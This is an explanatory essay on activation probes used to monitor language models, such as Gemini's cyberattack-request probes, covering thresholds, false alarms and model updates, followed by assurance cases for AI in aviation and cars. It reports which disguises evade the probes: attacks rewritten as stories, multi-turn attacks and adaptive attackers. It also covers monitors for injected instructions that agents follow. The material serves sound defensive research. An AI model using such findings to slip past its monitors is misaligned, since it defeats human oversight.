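Operators of language models often know in advance which property to look for, because a written policy names it. A policy might forbid helping anyone break into computer systems without permission. No program can apply that rule directly to text, just as none can apply "detect all pedestrians" directly to pixels. But people recognise most violations, so they can label examples and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

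### From a written policy to an alarm

To train a probe, developers first turn the policy into labelled examples. For Gemini, security experts labelled questions such as how to carry out an SQL injection (an attack that smuggles commands into a website's database) as violations. A request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 counted as harmless. The training set had 3,175 examples.

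A program then runs each example through the language model and stores the activations of one layer, in this case from halfway through the model. A text of $n$ tokens yields $n$ vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, which researchers also call hidden states. A linear probe gives each token a score,

$$s_j=w\cdot x_j+b,$$

and pooling combines the token scores into a single score $S$ for the whole text. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

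$$-\ell\,\ln\sigma(S)-(1-\ell)\,\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(S)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless text, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the concept models. Rating a real violation at 0.9 costs 0.11, and rating it at 0.1 costs 2.30.

Someone has to choose the score above which the system raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. In their weighting, a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights are part of the requirement, although they aren't in the written policy.

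### Pooling scores over a long text

The simplest ways to pool are to take the mean, the maximum or a weighted average:

$$S_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n s_j,\qquad S_{\text{max}}=\max_j s_j,\qquad S_{\text{att}}=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}\,s_j}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot x_j}}.$$

The weighted average is attention pooling. A second trained vector, $q$, determines how much each token counts.

An invented request of ten tokens shows how they differ. Four consecutive tokens name the attack and score 5 each, the other six score −1, and the system raises an alarm when the combined score is above 0. For attention pooling, each token that scores 5 has $q\cdot x_j=4$, which gives it about 55 times the weight of a token that scores −1. Suppose the same request is then hidden in long, harmless code whose tokens all score −1. The last column of the table gives the highest average over any ten consecutive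 tokens.

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Attention | Best window of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.4 | 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Request within 1,000 tokens | −0.98 | 5 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Request within 10,000 tokens | −1.0 | 5 | −0.87 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one scoring 5 | −1.0 | 5 | −0.97 | −0.4 |

The mean hides the attack once enough code surrounds it. Attention pooling hides it only in longer texts, where thousands of tokens with small weights together outweigh four with large weights. The maximum never hides the attack, but a single misleading token is enough to cause a false alarm. Such errors add up over tokens as they do over pixels, so even one misleading token in a million would be too many for very long texts. The window gives the correct result in all four rows because it requires several high scores close together.

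### The Gemini probes on long inputs

This problem matters in practice for Gemini, which accepts inputs of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short texts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They built long test inputs by surrounding requests with code from public repositories. The harmless test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

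They compared the usual kinds of pooling with several new designs. MultiMax computes several scores per token, takes the maximum of each over the text and adds these maxima. The design they selected for further experiments uses attention pooling within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The attention weights make it more sensitive to a single striking token than the plain windows in the example are. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best versions, to test about 2,500 designs. The comparison included three Gemini models prompted to classify each request.

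| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Short attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Attention in windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
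| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The results match the invented example. The linear probe with mean pooling looks usable on short attacks but misses almost every attack inside a long text. Using windows fixes most of this without any long training texts. AlphaEvolve's design did depend partly on long texts, because the scores that guided its search were computed on a set that included some.

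In Kramár and colleagues' main table, Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The order also depends on how errors are weighted. When they let a missed attack count only a fifth as much and chose the thresholds again, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%), but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

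Cost is a stronger argument for probes. The language model computes the activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a second language model that reads every request. The two can also be combined using two thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is at most $\tau_1$, flags it if the score is at least $\tau_2$, and passes the rest to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The study reports the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is clear, but the error bars are wide enough that the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

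Combining the probe with Flash can work better than using either alone because they make different mistakes. On attacks disguised by published tricks for getting round safeguards, the selected probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that emerged only over several turns of conversation, but the training set contained just 41 examples of this kind. Google DeepMind has deployed probes based on this work, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

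### When violations are rare

Violations may make up half of a test set, but in real traffic nearly all exchanges are harmless. For example, if one exchange in 100,000 breaks the policy, and a probe catches 90% of violations and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, ten million exchanges would give the following counts.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 violations | 90 | 10 |
| 9,999,900 harmless exchanges | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |

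At the assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only 90 of about 10,090 alarms are real, or 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests, seven times the assumed rate.

An automatic second check removes many false alarms, but probably fewer than one would expect from its average accuracy. Flash wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary requests but 14% of harmless security questions, which are probably common among the probe's false alarms. If Flash confirms 14% of the false alarms and 91% of the real ones, about 1,480 alarms remain, of which 82 (5.5%) are real. People could review that many alarms, but with so few real ones, they would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

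The AUROC, the usual score for probes, is a poor guide to how well a probe works when few false alarms are allowed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it retrieves. The probe's AUROC for single attempts was 0.92. Gao then counted a task as flagged if any of ten attempts at it raised an alarm, and set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A strict threshold depends on the few safe examples with the highest scores, which hardly affect the AUROC.

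False alarms also add up over repeated checks. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per exchange can raise a false alarm in up to 2% of harmless conversations with 20 exchanges. If an alarm stops the whole conversation, the calibration sample should therefore consist of whole conversations.

The sample of harmless cases used to set the threshold must also be large enough. The $3/n$ rule requires about 60 independent cases to limit false alarms to 5%, and about 3,000 to limit them to 0.1%. One of Gao's four data sets had only 23, too few to justify any threshold, so the monitor had to abstain. Even with a large enough sample, the false-alarm limit may not hold if the cases differ from those in operation. Two of the monitors for hidden instructions had thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms but produced 19% and 20% on new tasks.

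### Changes of server and model

A probe can receive slightly different activations for the same text, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, since each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The order can change with the number of requests a server processes together.

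Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often the verdicts of 768 probes on three language models changed when the batch size and numerical precision were varied. The verdict changed in 0.076% of cases for probes that read the end of the prompt, and in 2.8% for probes that read the 20th generated token. Nearly all of the changes at the 20th token occurred because the generated text differed. Rounding had changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose, and the answers then diverged. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of the cases with different tokens and in 0.15% of those where all the recorded tokens matched.

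Accuracy at the 20th token changed by only 0.3 percentage points, because nearly as many verdicts became correct as became wrong. An engineer checking that a monitor behaves the same on a new server should therefore compare individual verdicts rather than overall accuracy. The tasks were recognising spam and the tone of film reviews, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Some comparisons also changed the type of processor, so its separate effect is unknown.

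Replacing the model is a much bigger change. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under mild conditions their final-layer vectors differ only by a fixed linear map and a shift. Every linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other. For example, if the second model's vectors are double the first model's, the counterpart's weights are half as large. But real models don't agree exactly, and nobody knows the map in advance.

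Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid having to find it. They choose a few hundred reference texts $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and describe a new text $x$ by its angles to them,

$$\theta_i(x)=\arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert},$$

where $g$ joins the activations of all layers into one vector. The angles mean the same thing for every model, even if the vectors have different lengths. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run unchanged on another's, which needs no new labels. Ordinary probes copied between two models with vectors of equal length did no better than chance.

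On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the amount by which the original AUROC exceeded 0.5. For unsafe answers to one collection of prompts, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86, which keeps 81%. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos fixed the false-alarm rate at 10%. Some transfers failed completely. A transferred probe that predicts whether a mathematical solution will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the model's hidden states did contain the information. Only labelled examples from the new model would have revealed this failure, so the method reduces the need for training data more reliably than the need for test data. Training a model can also make probes on it less reliable, so the probes need to be tested again after every update.

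### Running a probe during generation

Servers process many requests at once and combine their tokens into one large table of vectors, whose rows change at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that works out which request and token each row belongs to. In some models, a layer's first output is only the latest contribution to the running total on which the probe was trained, so the library adds the missing part. A test before release checks that the library's vectors match those from a simpler system to within 0.1%. Without such a check, evidence about a probe's accuracy might not apply to the deployed version.

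An operator can run the probe inline, where it can stop the answer before the next token, or alongside the model, where it causes no delay but can only report. For an inline probe, the operator must decide whether the model continues or stops when the probe takes too long. Continuing lets unchecked text through, and stopping cuts off harmless answers. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that ran alongside the model and took about twice as long per token as the model did. Depending on the setting, the system either skipped about half of the activations or generated text at half the speed.

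With normal probes, the slowdown was too small to distinguish from random variation. But Khatri measured it only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. On a graphics processor the model takes much less time per token, so the probe would take up a larger share of the running time.

### Labels, topic and wording

Under a policy against unauthorised break-ins, whether to allow a request for a program that finds open ports on a network depends on who owns the network. Annotators may have to label the request without knowing this, and the probe learns from their labels. The labels therefore stand in for the requirement, and the probe's accuracy measures how well it agrees with them. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors they measured. Bakker and Louizos used safety labels from another language model, Llama Guard, so a probe that matched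 the labels perfectly would reproduce Llama Guard's mistakes. Similarly, when a language model grades finished texts, its mistakes carry over into the grades.

An argument for using labels is that the written policy was never precise enough to check against, and labelling forces someone to settle the unclear cases. This works as long as the people responsible for the policy review those decisions. In safety engineering terms, testing the probe against the labels is verification, and asking whether the labels express the policy is validation.

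A probe may also respond to the topic of a text rather than to the violation. Harmless security questions test this, because a probe that detected only the topic would flag most of them. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of them while catching 91% of short attacks, so it must detect more than the topic. Still, 6.7% is almost ten times its rate for ordinary requests, so people who work in computer security would get far more false alarms than other users.

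It is harder to rule out that a probe relies on the wording of the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to tell whether a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in retrieved data had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the activations that produced the answer. Others used activations from a rerun on the same text after it had been reformatted, placed after an added instruction, or paraphrased. The original activations gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, and the best reruns came within 0.014 of that. The paraphrases gave 0.87 to 0.91.

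Most of the monitors' success therefore did not depend on the computation that produced the answer, and exact wording mattered more. These monitors are trained additions to the whole model and can learn more than a linear probe, so the figures may not apply to linear probes. Relying on the text is acceptable for detecting a forbidden request, because the violation is in the text. This reliance is a serious weakness if someone presents the probe as evidence of what the model intends. Even when a property can be read from the activations, the model may not use it.

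### RepV and its probability

Labels can also come from a formal check. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a robot's plan, written as a short program, obeys a rule in ordinary language such as "Yield to pedestrian". A language model, called the interpreter, first gives a verdict and a reason. For 400 training plans, Yang and colleagues also had the rules as temporal logic formulas, and they determined the correct verdicts with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a plan.

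A text model then turns each plan and reason into 1,536 numbers, and a small network compresses them to ten. In this ten-dimensional latent space, training separates the cases where the interpreter was right from those where it was wrong. A new rule does not have to be written as a formula. If a new case falls on the "wrong" side, RepV reverses the interpreter's verdict. The numbers represent the text of the plan and the reason, not the activations of the model that wrote the plan.

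In one example, the interpreter classified a plan for crossing an intersection as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The case was 1.10 from the centre of the wrong verdicts and 1.25 from the centre of the right ones. RepV gave a 97.1% probability that the interpreter was wrong, and the model checker confirmed that the plan obeyed the rule. RepV's verdicts matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time on driving tasks, and at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone that were not in the training data.

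The probability comes from 400 further cases with known verdicts. If the new case lies at distance $d$ from the nearest centre, then

$$\hat p=P(\text{a case belongs to that centre's group}\mid\text{its distance from the centre is at most } d).$$

The formula averages over all known cases up to distance $d$, although the new case lies at distance $d$ itself. Suppose 100 known cases lie within $d$, and the nearest 90 all belong to the group but only seven of the outer ten do. The formula gives 97%, while an estimate from the outer ten, which are most like the new case, would be 70%. Unlike the conformal bounds on masks, the formula also doesn't allow for chance in a sample of 400.

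Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" if the interpreter's verdict matches the model checker's, even when both verdicts are that the plan is dangerous. The probability applies only to this match, for plans and rules drawn from the same distribution as the 400 cases, which excludes the legged robot and the drone. It does not cover whether the formula expresses what people mean by the rule, or whether the robot's sensors work. A robot can stop every time `pedestrian_observed()` returns "true" and still hit someone its camera missed.

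## What an assurance case can claim from these checks

In an assurance case, engineers have to connect results such as an AUROC of 0.96 for a runway monitor, or a 97% probability from RepV, to a hazard and to whatever the regulator requires. Such results do not show on their own that an aircraft or a robot is safe. In aviation, EASA's guidance contains much more about a system's inputs, outputs and users than about its activations.

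### What EASA asks applicants to monitor

EASA's March 2024 guidance sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Four of them concern monitoring. The last column lists suggested checks for a runway detector.

| Objective | Ability the system should have | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Monitor that inputs stay within the design domain, in range and distribution | Compare distance, bank angle and brightness with their limits |
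| EXP-06 | Monitor that outputs stay within performance limits | Compare the widths of the runway's near and far ends |
| EXP-07 | Monitor that confidence in the output is high enough | Compare a calibrated score with a threshold |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of these checks | Store every alarm with its image |

The word "distribution" in EXP-05 adds a lot of work for the applicant, who needs logs from many flights as well as an alarm. A monitor that checks one image at a time can detect that an image is too dark, but not that too many images are dark. If the designers assumed that 10% of landings happen at dusk and the real share is 60%, every image may still be within its limits. EASA also expects the pilot's training to include procedures for handling these alarms.

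### Does "situation representation" mean activations?

Valentin and colleagues interpret this guidance as a call to monitor a network's inputs, its outputs and, under objectives HF-01, HF-03 and HF-05, the features it computes in between. Under HF-01, a system should build its own "situation representation". But EASA introduces this term as the machine equivalent of a pilot's situation awareness. It covers information about the surroundings, the system and the user, which the system processes to predict how things will develop.

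The neighbouring objectives make sense only for a picture of this kind. Under HF-03, the system should share its picture with the user and change it on request. A pilot might tell a virtual co-pilot that the left runway is closed, but wouldn't ask it to change the value of a hidden activation. Under HF-05, the system should notice a poor strategy and argue for a better one. EASA wrote these objectives for Level 2B, where a person and a system work towards a common goal and adjust their plans together. A detector that only gives the pilot guidance is closer to Level 1, assistance. EASA's notes on HF-01 also cover access to aircraft data and sufficient computing power, but don't mention hidden layers.

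An applicant who submitted sparse features as evidence for HF-01 would probably not address what HF-01 requires. To be fair to Valentin and colleagues, they call a network's activations only a "proxy" for its picture of the situation, and if the network has such a picture, its activations must contain it.

Such evidence suits two other objectives better. Under EXP-02, the applicant provides explanations that help engineers find leftover bias and rule out unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant selects and documents the methods for producing them. EASA's examples of these methods include finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of a network, and Valentin and colleagues did something similar when they displayed the patches for each direction. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects better methods to emerge, so an applicant may use evidence from activations but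 does not have to use any particular kind.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

The 2024 guidance is not binding, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It will probably influence the binding rules, because EASA is basing its rulemaking on it. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

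EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The deadline for comments was 12 August 2026.

Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard, which suggests that it covers how engineers develop and certify a system rather than particular measurements on activations. The committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE plans companion documents for mid-2027, including one with supporting information.

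ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in cars, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, summarise it as requiring an argument that an AI-based function meets its safety requirements with sufficient confidence. As summarised, this lets developers use evidence from outputs, activations or both. They describe an older standard, ISO 21448, as satisfied if output errors will not lead to hazardous behaviour, which is a check on the whole system.

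### From a hazard to a named concept

Goal structuring notation (GSN) presents an assurance case as a tree. A goal is a claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe". A strategy explains how smaller goals together establish a larger one, and a solution is the evidence at the end of a branch. Other nodes record context and assumptions. Someone who doubts the top claim can follow the branches down to its evidence.

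*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) draws such a tree for neural networks in cars. It leads from the safe system to each hazard, and from there to each network fault that could cause it. To argue that these faults are unlikely, engineers need good results on representative tests, robustness against small changes, and a sensible internal structure. Schwalbe and Schels include the internal structure because they consider the possible inputs too complex for tests alone. At the end of this branch, engineers have to show through concept analysis that the network uses the essential concepts, and through methods such as formal verification that it combines them sensibly.

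They tested only the concept analysis, on a small traffic sign classifier. Their best method located the digit 3 with an average intersection over union of 0.47, about the same as for eyes in Mask R-CNN. It had to examine a window of activations covering the whole digit, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look alike.

An example from Costa de Araujo and colleagues can fill in the tree. In it, a car drives itself on a motorway and prompts the driver to take over when a classifier recognises a Roadwork sign, a white triangle with a red border and a construction-site symbol. The hazard is that the classifier misses the sign and the car enters the construction zone without an attentive driver. The percentages in this version of the argument are invented.

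| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The car asks the driver to take over before every construction zone that has a sign. |
| Strategy | Consider each network fault that could prevent the request. |
| Goal (requirement) | The network recognises the sign in at least 98% of the images that show it. |
| Goal (concepts) | It misses each of the four concepts in at most 0.4% of these images, and adds a wrong concept in at most 0.4%. |
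| Solution | Concept predictions compared with labels on test images |
| Goal (rule) | If it finds these four concepts and no others, it answers "Roadwork". |
| Solution | A test or proof of the stage that turns concepts into an answer |
| Assumption | The driver can take over in time. |

By the union bound, at least one of the five possible concept errors occurs in at most 5 × 0.4% = 2% of the images. In the other images, at least 98%, the concepts are correct and the rule ensures the correct answer. The limits on the concepts have to be stricter than the limit on the sign, because if each error could occur in 2% of images, the argument would guarantee a correct answer in only 90%. Whether 98% per image is enough to prevent the hazard depends on how many images the car takes of each sign and whether the misses tend to occur together.

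### A network that decides through named concepts

In an ordinary network, this argument has a gap, because a concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the answer. Costa de Araujo and colleagues close the gap with a concept bottleneck model. Its first part, $g$, turns an image $x$ into 43 yes-or-no answers, such as "red border" or "digit 8". Its second part, $f$, receives only these answers and chooses one of 43 kinds of sign:

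$$c=g(x)\in\{0,1\}^{43},\qquad \hat y=f(c).$$

Anything in the image that does not change $c$ cannot change the result. This restriction makes the model less accurate. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained this model and an ordinary network 50 times each, using the same architecture for $g$ and the ordinary network.

| | Concept bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average | 97.34% | 99.06% |
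| Accuracy, best run | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision, average over classes | 96.70% | 98.66% |
| Recall, average over classes | 95.72% | 98.63% |

On the 12,630 test images, the bottleneck model averaged about 336 errors and the ordinary one about 119. Costa de Araujo and colleagues note that the gap is smaller between the best runs, but this holds only in percentage points, as the ratio of errors rises from 2.8 to 4.1. For Roadwork signs, recall was about two points lower on average.

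They attribute part of the loss to the strict yes-or-no answers. Earlier research had achieved higher accuracy by passing on the raw scores, but a score can carry information beyond whether its concept is present. For example, if "red border" scored 0.93 on Yield signs and 0.97 on Roadwork signs, $f$ could tell the two apart without the construction-site symbol. Researchers call this leakage, and it would reopen the gap in the argument.

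For one trained model, Costa de Araujo and colleagues counted how often the concepts and the sign were right.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

They interpret the zero as evidence that the model is coherent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they assigned concepts to each kind of sign, not to each image, so the 12,288 images have at most 43 different lists of concepts among them. Testing $f$ on all of these lists would take 43 runs and no images.

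A much stronger test of $f$ is feasible. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose rules that require $g$, in operation, to find exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour, three digits and three symbols. About 15 million combinations of concepts satisfy these rules. A computer could run $f$ on all of them and check, for instance, that every combination that includes a triangle and a construction-site symbol leads to "Roadwork". This would settle the rule branch of the argument without a specialised verifier.

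The concept branch is harder to settle because concepts are assigned to each kind of sign, so $g$ could recognise the whole sign and list its usual concepts without responding to the symbol itself. In one error consistent with this, $g$ got seven concepts wrong for a badly degraded image of an ice warning and returned blue, round and an arrow to the bottom right, which is the complete description of a "Keep right" sign. Images that combine concepts in new ways, such as a construction-site symbol on a round blue sign, would test whether $g$ recognises concepts this way.

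The ice warning also breaks none of the rules for use in operation, because blue, round and one arrow are a permitted combination. The only Roadwork sign that the best bottleneck model missed breaks none of them either. The model detected the white triangle and the red border but not the symbol, and classified the sign as "Yield". The rules did flag a priority sign for which $g$ detected no colour or shape.

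Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest measuring an error's severity by the number of wrong concepts. For this car, however, the dangerous error has one wrong concept, and the error with seven does not affect the handover. The count is more useful for finding badly degraded images than for ranking risks.

### Errors of the checker

In a bottleneck model, a missed symbol is the network's own mistake. If engineers instead attach a separate concept detector to an ordinary network, they have to determine whether the network or the detector failed, because detector errors, even at a rate of a few percent, can hide the failures they are looking for or be mistaken for them. They can address this by making the detector's accuracy a goal in the tree, with its own limit and evidence.

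In a paper for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) takes a similar position on AI-based tools. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its outputs. If safety work relies on unverified outputs, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. By this standard, inspecting every alarm from a concept detector is not enough to exempt it from qualification, because nobody has verified its output on the images that raised no alarm.

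### Failing together

Engineers might run a bottleneck model beside an ordinary network and ask the driver to take over if either recognises the sign. The car then misses a sign only if both do:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{network misses})\times P(\text{checker misses}\mid\text{network misses}).$$

Suppose the ordinary network misses 1% of signs and the bottleneck model misses 2%. If their errors are independent, 0.02% of signs are missed by both. But the two networks learned from the same photographs, and blur or shadow can affect both, so their errors may not be independent. If the bottleneck model misses half of the signs that the ordinary network misses, 0.5% of signs are missed by both, which is 25 times as many.

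An assurance case therefore cannot simply multiply the two error rates. Engineers have to measure the checker's error rate on signs that the network has missed, and these are rare. If the network misses 1% of signs, they need about 10,000 labelled images of signs to collect 100 misses. Even if the checker catches all 100, the $3/n$ rule shows only that it fails on fewer than 3% of such signs.

Shared labels can hide errors completely. If an annotator labels a Roadwork sign as "Yield", the bottleneck model's concept labels for that image will also describe a Yield sign. A model that repeats the mistake is then scored as fully correct on both the sign and the concepts.

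One remedy is independent control of the data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped development process that adds steps for data and training to the usual V-shaped one. Developers keep the test images out of the training cycle. A final independent verification checks that they used the data correctly and that the data are complete and representative enough for the requirements.

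This can reveal that the collection contains no snow, but it does not make two networks trained on that collection independent. The sparse features of the runway detector have the same limitation, because they come from the same four image sources as the detector. A checker that uses a different source of information is better. For the construction zone, the source could be a traffic service broadcasting the positions of roadworks. The service would have errors too, but blur and shadow would not cause them.

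### Requirements with something missing

The missed Roadwork sign also shows that the list of concepts is incomplete, because it contains "triangle" but not the direction in which the triangle points. The triangle points down on a Yield sign and up on a Roadwork sign. If the list included direction, engineers could add a rule that an upward-pointing triangle must contain a symbol. The error would then trigger an alarm, provided that $g$ got the direction right.

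The top goal leaves a larger gap because it covers only construction zones that have a sign. If the wind has blown the sign over, or the workers have put out only cones, the network can meet every requirement in the tree and the car can still drive into the zone.

Valentin and colleagues present their features as necessary conditions. Engineers have a reason to reject a network that fails such a condition, and a network that passes has one less known way to fail. An argument built on these conditions can be useful even if no list of requirements for images is ever complete, provided it doesn't claim that correct concepts make the network safe. The tree by Schwalbe and Schels uses concepts in this way, next to separate branches for tests and robustness.

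Because of these gaps, the case needs validation and repeated revision. Costa de Araujo and colleagues recommend repeating the safety analysis whenever operation reveals a new weakness. The records requested in EASA's guidance support this, since they let the applicant detect unexpected behaviour in daily use. For the car, it would be useful to record every time a driver took over near a construction zone without a request. Revising the list of concepts will be harder for other tasks. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are relatively easy to define for traffic signs and harder for pedestrians.

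### After an update

A concept detector, like a probe on a language model, may stop working when engineers retrain the network whose activations it reads. If they retrain only $g$ in the bottleneck model, however, the names of the 43 answers and $f$ stay the same. The evidence for the rule remains valid, and they only have to collect the evidence for the concepts again.

A table in EASA's guidance lists the objectives that apply again after a change. The applicant can reuse earlier evidence for some objectives and some kinds of change, but the monitoring objectives apply again after all four kinds of change in the table.

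This works only if the operator knows about the change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications depend on language models from other companies, which can change without notice. After such a change, the assurance case describes a model that is no longer in use. Operators can insist on a fixed version or rerun the checks regularly. Lee and colleagues propose connecting the claims in the case to live measurements, so that a change in the results triggers a review.

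Repeating a test on successive versions of a network makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. Suppose a version that falls just short of a requirement has a 5% chance of passing. If a team tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantees drawn from it. A team that updates its network every month therefore needs a regular supply of newly labelled images, or a stricter threshold for each test.
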